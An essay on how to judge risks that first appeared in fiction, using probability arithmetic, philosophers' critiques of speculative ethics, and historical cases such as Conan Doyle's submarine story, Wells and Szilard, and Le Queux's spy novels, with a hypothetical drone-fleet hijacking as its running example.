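The arithmetic is easy to do for the drone attack. Suppose it takes five steps: somebody steals the signing key, the fleet accepts his program, the program gets past the collision sensors, the drones find people in the street, and nobody grounds the fleet in time. Suppose also that each step is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, which is about 33 per cent. Every step looks likely, yet the plan fails two times out of three. Someone reading the thriller meets the steps one at a time, finds each of them believable and has no occasion to multiply. (The assumptions behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign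 film about tiny drones that hunt people, need the same treatment.)

Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic. A thief clever enough to steal the key is more likely than most thieves to write a program that works, so the chance of the second step has to be estimated for that sort of thief. Almost any past event could also be divided into twenty steps, and a sceptic who does this to the attack and gives each step an 80 per cent chance gets a total of about 1 per cent.

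### Many routes to the same disaster

The plan in the thriller is also only one of the ways a fleet could end up attacking people. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) makes this point about human extinction, which could result from any of several known dangers or from one that nobody has foreseen. He cites Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. If seven independent events each have a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all of them happen is only 48 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52 per cent.

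Suppose there are twenty routes to a drone attack on a city, each with a 1 per cent chance, and no two of them can both happen. The chance of an attack is then 20 per cent. A critic could rightly call a novel about any one of these routes far-fetched, but would be badly wrong to conclude that the city faces little risk of an attack.

The routes have to be separate for this to work. If they were independent instead of mutually exclusive, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent, which is hardly different. But if all twenty depended on the same stolen key, and the chance of that theft were 2 per cent, the total could not be more than 2 per cent however many routes somebody listed. Anyone who says there are many ways a disaster could happen should therefore be ready to say what those ways are and what they have in common.

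Yudkowsky points out that reassurances can also be too detailed. Suppose the delivery company says its fleet is safe because of five precautions, each 80 per cent likely to work, independently of the others. If the city is safe only when all five work, the chance of safety is 33 per cent, the same as for the thief's plan. If any one of them would stop an attack by itself, the chance that all five fail is about one in three thousand. The company's list could look the same in both cases, so the council has to ask whether safety requires all five precautions or just one.

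A vivid scenario can also lead a government to spend money on the wrong defence. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and diverting resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. If a drone attack could happen in twenty ways, a switch that grounds the whole fleet is probably a better purchase than a stronger safe for the key.

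### What it means that a risk has appeared in fiction

Some people treat a risk's mere appearance in novels as a sign of foresight, and others treat it as a sign that the risk is nonsense. To tell who is right, we would need to know how often fiction depicts real risks and how often it depicts unreal ones. Nobody has those figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Counting cases instead of working with percentages can reduce errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men instead, the error rate fell to 25 per cent. It fell to 11 per cent when the students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

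Suppose there are 1,000 candidate risks, meaning dangers that somebody has proposed, and that 40 of them (4 per cent) are real and the other 960 are not.

| What fiction depicts | Real risks depicted | Unreal risks depicted | Chance that a depicted risk is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of real risks, 60% of unreal ones | 32 | 576 | 5.3% |
| 60% of real risks, 80% of unreal ones | 24 | 768 | 3.0% |

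The same results follow from the likelihood ratio. Before anyone looks at fiction, the odds that a candidate risk is real are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. In the first row, the ratio is 80 to 60, or 4/3, which raises the odds to 1 to 18. In the second row, it is 3/4, which lowers them to 1 to 32. Both changes are small, and the risk remains improbable either way.

It isn't obvious which row is closer to the truth. The first is more plausible if writers research carefully, and the second if they choose risks for their drama. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), excerpted in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), that "there are few things that can happen that have not been described somewhere". If writers have also described most of the things that can't happen, the ratio is close to one. For example, if fiction depicted 98 per cent of real risks and 95 per cent of unreal ones,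 the chance would rise from 4 per cent to 4.1 per cent.

The SF Encyclopedia estimates that for every correct prediction in science fiction a dozen were wrong, or correct only if one stretches the facts. That ratio alone is not a good reason to doubt a risk that has appeared in a story. In the first row of the table, fiction has eighteen unreal risks for every real one, yet appearing in fiction still counts slightly in a risk's favour. Even a carefully measured hit rate can't show whether an appearance counts for or against a risk without a comparison with risks that fiction left out. In the first case 8 of those 392 risks are real (2.0 per cent), and in the second 16 of 208 (7.7 per cent).

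### Clarke's prophets

In the same introduction, Clarke also wrote that at most one science fiction reader in a hundred would make a reliable prophet, but that nearly all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of the genre. These two claims are easy to confuse. The first is about how likely a science fiction reader is to be a reliable prophet, and the second is about how likely a reliable prophet is to read or write science fiction.

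Imagine a city of a million adults, of whom 100,000 read science fiction. Suppose that 1,000 of those readers are reliable prophets and that nobody else is. Then every reliable prophet reads science fiction, as Clarke says. Learning that a stranger reads it raises the chance that she is a reliable prophet tenfold, from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, but there is still a 99 per cent chance that she is not one.

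People make the same mistake about risks. An admirer of science fiction lists real dangers that appeared in stories first and concludes that the next danger in a story is probably real. Her list is at most evidence that real dangers tend to appear in fiction, because it doesn't count the unreal ones that appeared there too. A sceptic may reply that most dangers in science fiction never arrive. He may well be right, but most dangers that people propose anywhere never arrive, so he hasn't shown that fiction makes a danger less likely to be real.

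Clarke gave no data for either half of his remark, and as a science fiction writer he had a personal stake in the second. He called a critical reading of the genre "essential training" for anyone who wants to look more than ten years ahead. But he also said that anybody with enough imagination to assess the future would inevitably be attracted to the genre. If so, imagination alone may explain the successful prophecies. Unreliable prophets may read just as much science fiction. In Arsov's excerpts, Clarke also makes clear that he was concerned with what could be done, not when. In the foreword he added in 1999, he wrote that the book is about the possible, "not, be it noted, the probable".

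### After somebody has checked the argument

A story about a risk gives you some reason to think the risk is real, but it adds almost nothing once you have examined the argument for the risk. Similarly, seeing a neighbour carrying an umbrella gives you some reason to think it is raining, but adds almost nothing once you have looked out of the window.

Suppose the council's engineer audits the delivery company and finds that one key signs every update, that the key has been copied, and that nothing would stop a hostile program. Suppose also that such findings are fifty times as likely (another invented number) if the attack is a real risk as they are if it isn't. If the odds start at 1 to 24, the findings raise the chance that the risk is real to 68 per cent. If a councillor insists on counting the film against the engineer's findings, at the less favourable ratio of three quarters, the chance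 falls to 61 per cent, which is still far too high to dismiss.

She shouldn't subtract even that much. Unreal risks get into films because scriptwriters don't have to check whether a plan would work, but the engineer has checked. Counting the film in the engineer's favour would be a similar mistake. If real risks appear in fiction more often than unreal ones, it is probably because some writers do their research, and the council now has better research of its own.

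There are exceptions. The thriller writer may have designed drones and described a weakness that the engineer overlooked, in which case the engineer should check it. A thief may also get the plan from the book. The SF Encyclopedia suggests that something like this happened on a much larger scale with space flight, because the American government might never have got away with spending so much on it if science fiction hadn't made so many people want it. A thriller that gives thieves ideas makes an attack more likely, even if it was no evidence of one when it came out. To estimate how much more likely, the police would need to know how many of its readers could get hold of a key.

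## Five things "unscientific" can mean, and when each objection holds

After the engineer presents her audit, a councillor may stop talking about the film and object instead that the warning is unscientific. That can mean at least five things: the idea came from fiction, nobody can test it, nothing like it has ever happened, known science or engineering rules it out, or it takes attention from harms people are suffering now. Of these, only a conflict with known science or engineering would show that the attack won't happen.

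### Where the idea came from

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, and the dream is no argument against it. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it.

In another essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines somebody who gets yes-or-no questions wrong 99.99 per cent of the time. You could be right almost always by believing the opposite of what he said, but to be wrong so reliably he would first have to work out nearly all the right answers. Similarly, a danger's appearance in a film would be a strong reason to disbelieve in it only if scriptwriters could tell which dangers are unreal and chose those, and they don't have that ability.

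Sometimes the critic also misunderstands the warning. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that critics of warnings about advanced AI often attack the plots of films, and that some have attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. Most of the writers he had studied dismissed the idea of a robot uprising and feared a machine that was indifferent to people rather than one that hated them.

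Pointing to a speaker's financial interest is also an argument from origin. Some people say that chipmakers dismiss the dangers of AI as science fiction because they want to sell chips, and others say that AI companies talk up the dangers to make their products sound powerful. Either claim could be true without making the speaker's argument any weaker. In the drone city, the delivery company will lose money if the council grounds its fleet, and the consultant who recommends grounding it sells secure storage for keys. A councillor who ignores one of them for that reason has to ignore the other too, which leaves only the audit as evidence.

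Interests do matter when the council has to take somebody's word for something it can't check. It should trust the company's assurances less, and give extra weight to an admission by the company's own engineer that one key signs every update. Interests can also affect which arguments people hear. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that when rich or passionate people have mobilized on only one side of an issue, all the possibilities under discussion may seem to point the same way. That is a good reason to look for the missing arguments, but not to reject the ones already made.

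In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has a hidden motive. They are right not to, although their introduction promises to reveal the critics' motivations "implicitly".

### Testing one step at a time

Some warnings really are untestable. Suppose a man tells the council that the drones have become conscious and are hiding it until the day they strike. If a drone behaves normally, he says it is hiding its consciousness. No observation could count against his claim, so it gives the council no reason to ground the fleet.

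The hijacking, by contrast, can be tested in parts. Nobody wants to test the whole plan by letting it happen, but a security firm can try to steal the key, and the company can load a hostile program onto one drone in a locked hangar. It can also put mannequins in front of the cameras and time how long its staff take to ground the fleet. Risk analysts don't have to cause a nuclear accident to estimate its probability. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, points out that they have elaborate methods for estimating the probability of accidents that, like nuclear ones, depend on complicated chains of technical events.

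Testing the steps separately can still miss problems. A program that works in a hangar may fail when four thousand drones are competing for the same radio channels. The methods are also of little use when nobody knows what the machine will look like, as with much of nanotechnology, the engineering of structures measured in millionths of a millimetre. Critics feared self-replicating systems that would replace the human race, while enthusiasts hoped for tiny devices that would revive frozen bodies. Nobody knew whether either was feasible, and Hansson observes that each side was well aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own. "You can't test that" was a fair reply to both the fears and the hopes.

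### No record of it happening

Every kind of event has a first occurrence, so the lack of a precedent can't show by itself that something is safe. How strong the evidence is depends on how many opportunities the event has had to occur and how rare the danger is. Suppose that 300 cities have each had a drone fleet for one year and nobody has hijacked any of them. If the chance of a hijacking were 1 per cent per city per year, and the cities were independent, a clean record would occur only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times), so the true chance is probably lower. But if the chance were 0.2 per cent, a clean record would occur about 55 per cent of the time, so the record is very little evidence against a danger that rare.

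They are also evidence about only the kind of fleet that was flying then. If the company gives its drones new software next month, much of the old record may no longer apply.

*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) describes the mistake of treating something as impossible because nobody has shown it to be possible. Betz's example is the IPCC's 2001 report, which based its range for future sea level rise entirely on simulations from climate models that left out an important cause, the melting of the polar ice sheets. The scientists had no simulation of a higher rise, but they had no good reason to rule one out. After other researchers objected, the IPCC added upper bounds that did not depend on the simulations alone.

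Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) calls a possibility "verified" if someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, and "falsified" if someone has shown that it is inconsistent. Many warnings have been neither verified nor falsified, and the lack of a precedent does not change that.

Writing a story doesn't show that its events are possible either. Betz argues that a computer simulation shows a future to be possible only if all its assumptions, taken together, are consistent with current science. Novels seldom meet that standard, and Betz doubts that most simulations of the climate or the economy do.

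### What science rules out

An engineer can answer the warning by showing, not just asserting, that the drones' batteries can't get them to the city centre. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would turn all the ordinary water on Earth into more of itself and end life on the planet. Kurt Vonnegut had described a very similar substance, ice-nine, in his novel *Cat's Cradle* six years before. According to Hansson, chemistry ended the scare, because the properties claimed for polywater were highly implausible and researchers soon showed that it didn't exist. The resemblance to Vonnegut's novel didn't settle whether the danger was real.

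Some ways of ruling out a danger are better than others. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the world's biggest particle accelerator, started up, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Its safety reviewers argued that no consistent theory allows such black holes both to be stable and to grow. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that refuting every proposed theory doesn't prove the event impossible, because the right theory may be one nobody has thought of yet. Hansson gives an argument less exposed to this objection. Particles from outer space constantly hit the Earth with as much energy as the collider's or more, and the Earth is still here. That is reassuring whichever theory is true, as long as the two kinds of collision are alike in the relevant ways.

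Clarke collected experts' confident claims that something was impossible, and in *Profiles of the Future* he attributed them to two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't see, or won't admit, what follows from them. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of nitroglycerine contains only about a tenth of the energy needed for a gram of anything to escape the Earth, and concluded that the idea of shooting a rocket to the Moon was unsound. His arithmetic was roughly right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves it behind, so the energy of many tons of fuel can go into one small cabin.

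In a failure of imagination, an expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that nobody has discovered yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Nobody knew then that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in starlight. Clarke also classed the physicist Ernest Rutherford's scorn for atomic energy as a failure of imagination.

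The drone engineer's argument can be checked for both mistakes. Anybody who can do the sums can check whether she has made Bickerton's, by assuming that a drone must carry its battery there and back when an attacker wouldn't care about getting it home. Comte's mistake is harder to detect, but some arguments are much less vulnerable to it than others. New discoveries are very unlikely to overturn the conservation of energy, whereas "nobody knows how to build one" could stop being true next year. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) insists on a similar distinction between what the laws of nature allow and what people can build, and uses it against enthusiasts, who tend to assume that engineers can make anything physics doesn't forbid.

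Clarke was collecting cases in which experts wrongly called something impossible, so his examples don't show that such judgments are usually wrong. Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, whom Hansson quotes, draw too strong a conclusion from a similar list. They name telephones, radio, aeroplanes and other things once thought impossible or impractical, and suggest that it may be prudent to treat most predictions about future technology as reasonable until somebody proves otherwise. Like Clarke, they leave out the experts who were right, such as those who said perpetual motion machines were impossible.

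### When an "if" turns into a "then"

Nordmann also makes the strongest scholarly case against speculation about future technology. He wrote about the ethics of technologies that might remake human beings, such as those that would end ageing or connect minds directly to machines. He noticed that many arguments in this field begin with an "if" about a barely possible development, then treat the development as certain and conclude that its consequences demand attention now.

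One of Nordmann's examples concerns immortality. He does not dispute that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects to a shortened version of this claim, in which anyone who doubts that research can bring about immortality within a relevant period is already complicit in murder, however small the chance of success.

People can do the same with the drones. It is reasonable to tell a council, "If an intruder took over the fleet, he could kill hundreds of people." Asking "What will you say to the families?" assumes that the attack will happen. The council should ask what evidence there is that an intruder might take over the fleet, and a vivid description of the deaths doesn't provide any.

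Nordmann offers global warming as a contrast. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it down. Nobody, he says, was calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water. He doesn't object to invented cases. Philosophers have always used improbable ones to learn about their own values, but "they do not take them seriously enough to believe them."

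He also objects that ethical concern is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. While ethicists were discussing machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes deep in patients' brains to treat tremors and severe depression, and the current could change a patient's mood instantly. Hansson agrees that personality changes after brain treatment deserve attention well ahead of mind-reading. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about AI. She thinks people overestimate the danger that an armed, autonomous AI could wipe out humanity and massively underestimate the loss of privacy, the spread of faked videos and the effects of systems that give citizens a social score.

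This is an argument about priorities, and it can be right even when the distant danger is real. If the city's emergency office has only one planner, a week she spends on hijacked drones is a week she can't spend on the radio blackout. But to choose between them, she needs a rough estimate of how likely and how bad each would be, which the complaint about attention doesn't provide. Some work also helps with both kinds of problem. A drill for grounding the fleet quickly would be useful in a hijacking, a thunderstorm or the company's bankruptcy. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make the same point about AI, arguing that many technical problems matter for both present and future systems, so people needn't choose between them. That won't always be true, but Nordmann doesn't measure whether concern about distant dangers reduces concern about present ones.

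The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance, and that the issue of speculation was a distraction, since what matters is concentrating on whatever is most valuable. In a passage that Hansson quotes, she points out that some highly unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is still the best course. Her example, the fear that the collider would destroy the Earth, was unfortunate because physicists had a good answer to it, but her general point doesn't depend on that example.

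Some of Nordmann's own verdicts have aged badly. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that to assume there will be no human-level AI in 2050 is to make a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann objected that this asked people to consider the consequences of "something that remains incredible". Few people who have used the AI systems of 2026 would choose that word. Nordmann proposes a better test at the end of the same paper, where he says that a reasonable extrapolation can be recognized, for example, by the fact that it underwrites currently funded research. Several large companies are now openly paying to build machines of the kind Bostrom meant, so by that test a warning about them isn't idle speculation.

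Others have tried to say when speculation is acceptable. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology if people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't call it applied ethics. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* defends it more warmly, but asks scholars to explain what makes their speculation valuable and to avoid technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people decide.

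### Possibilities on the other side

Roache's argument raises an awkward problem, because there is no end to the terrible things that might conceivably happen. Hansson calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it has this form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So nobody should do A.

There is also a positive version, in which B is wonderful and everybody should therefore do A. Neither version includes an estimate of how likely B is.

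Such arguments are sometimes good enough. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. But people can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost anything anyone does could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. Hansson therefore warns against considering only the possibilities somebody happens to have mentioned, or choosing those that suit an opinion one already holds.

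Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is to check whether A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. For example, some people opposed nanotechnology because it might produce insect-sized flying robots that armies could use for attack. Hansson replies that armies could equally use them for spying, and that the robots might prevent a war if reliable intelligence about rivals makes war less likely. He admits that this assumption is controversial and doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

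The test of alternative causes is whether B is just as possible without A. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people who had nanotechnology and people who didn't. But any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever governments funded instead, so the warning gives no special reason to stop nanotechnology. Similarly, a councillor might object that a murderer could drive a lorry into a crowd without owning a drone. To answer her, the engineer would have to show that the fleet adds to the danger, for example by letting one person attack every district at once.

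The pistol example passes both tests. Pulling the trigger could bring no benefit worth the risk, and the visitor won't shoot himself if he leaves the pistol alone.

Hansson also applies this way of thinking to the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Scientists can't prove that it has never contributed to a case. But studies have found autism no more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated ones, and nobody has described a plausible mechanism. Without either kind of evidence, it is equally possible that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it. Parents can therefore disregard the possibility that the vaccine causes autism.

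Betz calls arguments based on these tests "weak and preliminary" because more detailed knowledge will make them obsolete. For example, two opposite possibilities cancel out only while nobody has a reason to think one more plausible. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies*, makes the tests part of a longer procedure. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions and ask scientists to refute them or make them more specific where possible. After applying the two tests, they take a surviving possibility more seriously if it is new, has no limits in space or time, or would disturb a complex system. Finally, they look for a course of action they could defend afterwards, however things turned out.

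### A precaution that costs 1

When the council has some idea of the probability, it can calculate whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a drone attack would do 1,000 units of damage, and a precaution costing 1 unit a year would halve that damage. If the yearly chance of an attack is *p*, the precaution saves an average of 500 × *p* units a year, which is more than it costs when *p* is greater than 1/500, or 0.2 per cent.

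If the chance of an attack this year is 1 per cent, the precaution is worth five times what it costs, even though the councillor who predicts no attack will be right 99 times out of 100. Showing that an event is improbable therefore does not show that nobody should prepare for it. She cannot rely on the 300 quiet years either, because such a record would be more likely than not even if the yearly chance were 0.2 per cent, the point at which the precaution is worth exactly what it costs.

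The calculation is only as reliable as its numbers. Betz warns against the "guru fallacy", treating an expert's guess as a probability without evidence that the expert knows about the particular question. Researchers have asked climate scientists for the chance of various upheavals, such as the shutdown of a major system of ocean currents, and in one such study the experts' answers were inconsistent with the laws of probability. The council needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 0.2 per cent, but sometimes nobody can determine even that. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that some systems, such as the global climate, can't be reliably predicted in terms of probabilities, and that people then need a separate method for justifying claims about what is possible, including the worst case.

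The city need not prepare for every disaster in every novel. It needs evidence for the size of the loss as well as for its probability, because an author can make the damage as large as she likes. If she rewrites the thriller so that the attack does damage worth 1,000,000, and the precaution still halves it, the break-even chance falls to one in 500,000, even though the real drones haven't changed.

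The costs also add up. Suppose the council reads 1,000 thrillers, each about a different disaster that would do damage worth 1,000, and buys a separate precaution against each disaster for 1 a year. It will spend 1,000 a year. If each disaster has a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent, the precautions will save an average of 50 a year. Together they cost 950 a year more than they save, even though each one looked cheap compared with the disaster it was meant for.

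Precautions can do harm, too. Suppose the council's precaution is a switch that grounds the whole fleet, and an intruder could use it to drop four thousand drones on the streets at once. If this has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would also do damage worth 1,000, the risk raises the switch's expected cost from 1 to 2 a year. The switch is then worth buying only if the chance of the original attack is above 0.4 per cent.

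Officials can also go wrong by choosing a reassuring scenario. In 2015 the German government asked an auditor whether the country's energy companies had saved enough to dismantle their nuclear power stations. According to Betz, the auditor found that the work would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, depending on the scenario, and that the companies had 38.3 billion. The economics minister concluded that they had saved enough, even though they were 39.1 billion short in the most expensive scenario.

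## Historical cases: warnings in fiction that came true, and alarms that did not

For well over a century, governments have had to decide how seriously to take alarming stories, and they have been both too credulous and too dismissive. In 1909 a British committee accepted a danger that was mostly imaginary, and in 1914 several British admirals dismissed one that was real.

### Conan Doyle's submarines

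Arthur Conan Doyle published "Danger!" in the Strand Magazine in July 1914, a month before Britain went to war with Germany. Norland, a small fictional country, is about to give in to a British ultimatum when Captain John Sirius persuades its king to leave the British fleet alone and send eight submarines after the merchant ships that bring Britain its food. Sirius sinks them whatever flag they fly. The British destroy Norland's port and fleet, but wheat nearly doubles in price, people starve, and Britain makes peace. Price (1996), in *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine*, works out from the dates in the story that this takes thirty-three days.

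The magazine's editor printed comments by naval experts with the story. According to the BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war*, the naval historian Arnold White thought Conan Doyle had found the Empire's weak point, "the precarious arrival of our food supply". But Admiral Sir Compton Domville called the story "most improbable" and compared it to Jules Verne. Admiral C. C. Penrose Fitzgerald did not think "any civilized nation will torpedo unarmed and defenceless merchant ships", and Admiral William Hannam Henderson did not believe anyone would sink neutral ones.

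The admirals had some grounds for this. The rules of the time allowed a warship to stop and search a merchant ship but not to sink it without warning, and a submarine had no room for a captured crew. Only one submarine had ever sunk a ship in war, at Charleston in 1864, and it sank as well. But Penrose Fitzgerald and Henderson were predicting how an enemy would behave, not raising an engineering objection. They assumed that he would keep to a rule even when breaking it might win him the war.

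Writing the warning as fiction may not have done it any harm. Lord Fisher, a former head of the Royal Navy, gave much the same warning in an official memorandum. (Hansard (1918) records a question in Parliament about one dated 14 May 1914.) Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, rejected it for the reason Penrose Fitzgerald gave, that no civilized nation would do such a thing.

Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone on 4 February 1915. In May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people. After the outcry the Germans limited their attacks, but in February 1917 they resumed attacking all merchant ships bound for Britain. By April they were sinking one in four ships that entered the war zone, and Britain had about six weeks' food left. The navy then began escorting merchant ships in convoys, and the country survived.

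So Conan Doyle was right about the method but wrong about the numbers. Price points out that eight submarines are too few for a blockade and that Britain starves much too quickly. Germany began the war with twenty-nine and still failed. In *Danger! and Other Stories*, Conan Doyle (1918) admitted that his favourite remedy, a tunnel to France, would not have helped much with food in that war, and that he had not foreseen how well the navy would cope.

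He had also expected less at the time than he later remembered. In *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids* (1915), a New York Times interview from the month the German blockade began, he explained that he had set the story some years ahead because submarines could not yet do what he described. The blockade, he said, "can have no serious effect on the war." By 1918 he was writing that the prediction had come true "even down to the smallest details". His account of when he wrote the story also changed. In *Sir Arthur Conan Doyle about Danger!*, a letter to the Daily Mail in October 1914, he said he had written it that spring, but in the 1918 preface he said it was about eighteen months before the war.

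Some Germans claimed that the story had given them the plan, and in 1917 their navy minister told parliament that Conan Doyle had been the only prophet of the economic war. The biographer Daniel Stashower, whom the BBC cites, doubts that Germany learned anything from the story. He thinks the claim was excellent propaganda because it made Sherlock Holmes's creator look like an accomplice. Conan Doyle had wanted the story to change British policy, but it did not.

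### Wells's atomic bombs

In *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells (1914) imagines a scientist called Holsten discovering in 1933 how to release the energy in atoms. Twenty years later, atomic engines reach industry and throw millions of people out of work. In 1956 a world war breaks out, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities. Unlike real atomic bombs, Wells's produce a continual explosion, according to the Nuclear Museum, and a character who looks down at one sees something like the crater of a small volcano. Wells took his science from the chemist Frederick Soddy and said so in the dedication.

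On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. This is the best-known dismissal of atomic power, though Rutherford wasn't answering Wells. He had a good reason for it, because the experiments of the day used far more energy than they released. Clarke put this scorn for atomic energy down to a failure of imagination.

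Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He had read Wells's novel in Berlin the year before and had thought of it only as fiction. Rutherford's remark set him thinking, and as he crossed a street he came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom of some element absorbed one neutron, split, and gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, which would give off four neutrons, and so on. After about eighty doublings, there would be roughly as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

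Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. He said later that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. (Wells's Holsten has a similar impulse. On the evening after his discovery, he wonders whether some secret association of wise men ought to look after it until the world is ready.)

Szilard did not know of any element that would behave as he needed, though people often tell this as the story of a visionary whom the experts ignored. He suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. The final version of his patent relied on heavy kinds of neutron that nobody had shown to exist, and nobody could have built a bomb from it, or probably even a working reactor. A physicist who read it in 1935 would have been sensible to put it aside. On 21 December 1938 Szilard himself wrote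 to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. In January he heard that Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, had found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron, and on 26 January he sent a telegram cancelling his letter.

Even then, physicists disagreed about how seriously to take it. As Szilard remembered it, he asked his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep the idea of a chain reaction quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, objected that ten per cent is not remote when it means that we may die of it. He was arguing that Fermi's own estimate was high enough to justify precautions.

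The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, eleven years earlier than in the novel. In a 1921 preface, Wells had written that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits".

The novel's influence is easy to exaggerate. The Nuclear Museum says it triggered Szilard's fascination with atomic energy, but Szilard himself credited Rutherford's dismissal of it. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces the idea to an exchange between scientific disciplines. Wells gave Szilard a vivid sense of what would follow if the physics worked, and Szilard acted on it by trying to keep the physics secret.

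That may have achieved little. Katja Grace investigated Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the summary of her conclusions in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military. Szilard had more success persuading physicists not to publish their results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to hold back a paper and several governments started weapons programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German project, but it was so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered.

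### Le Queux's spies

In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), William Le Queux imagined German agents all over Britain preparing for an invasion. He had already described the invasion itself in *The Invasion of 1910* (1906). The Daily Mail promoted his stories heavily, and the writer Graeme Shimmin, quoted in *1909, Le Queux, W. , Spies of the Kaiser*, says they were passed off as non-fiction.

Some people feared Germany without any prompting from novels. Hiley's *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* describes how a group led by the military correspondent of The Times visited Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, in June 1907. They brought a long memorandum on the danger of invasion and asked him to support an official inquiry. The government held one, which concluded in 1908 that a surprise invasion was not practicable while the navy controlled the sea.

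The warnings about spies had more effect. On 30 March 1909 a government committee met in secret to consider foreign espionage in Britain. Its first witness, according to The Independent's *Early secret agents*, was Colonel James Edmonds, the officer responsible for uncovering foreign spies. Edmonds was a friend of the novelist William Le Queux and drew on his work, and many of Edmonds's cases had come from members of the public who had noticed suspicious Germans. The committee believed him, and in October the government set up a Secret Service Bureau, which soon divided into the organizations now known as MI5 and MI6.

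Germany had a few agents in Britain, most of them interested in the navy, and British courts convicted several before the war. But the hidden army in Le Queux's stories did not exist. In his introduction to a modern edition of Le Queux's book, Hiley argues that it played a major part in the formation of MI5, inspired a generation of its officers and led them to hunt nationwide for an enemy who wasn't there. The book's effect is hard to separate from that of Le Queux's earlier stories, the newspapers, and the soldiers who wanted a counter-espionage service anyway. But at the very least, Le Queux gave those soldiers a public that was already looking for spies.

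The committee was right to ask for evidence and call a witness, but much of the evidence came from the same source as the alarm. If people have read that German waiters are spies, they will watch German waiters and report them, whether or not any of them is a spy. The likelihood ratio of such a report is therefore close to one, and fifty reports from readers of the same stories are not much stronger evidence than five. The committee would have learned more by looking for things a real agent has to do, such as sending letters abroad and receiving money. The new bureau later caught several of the real agents by opening their post.

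### Grey goo

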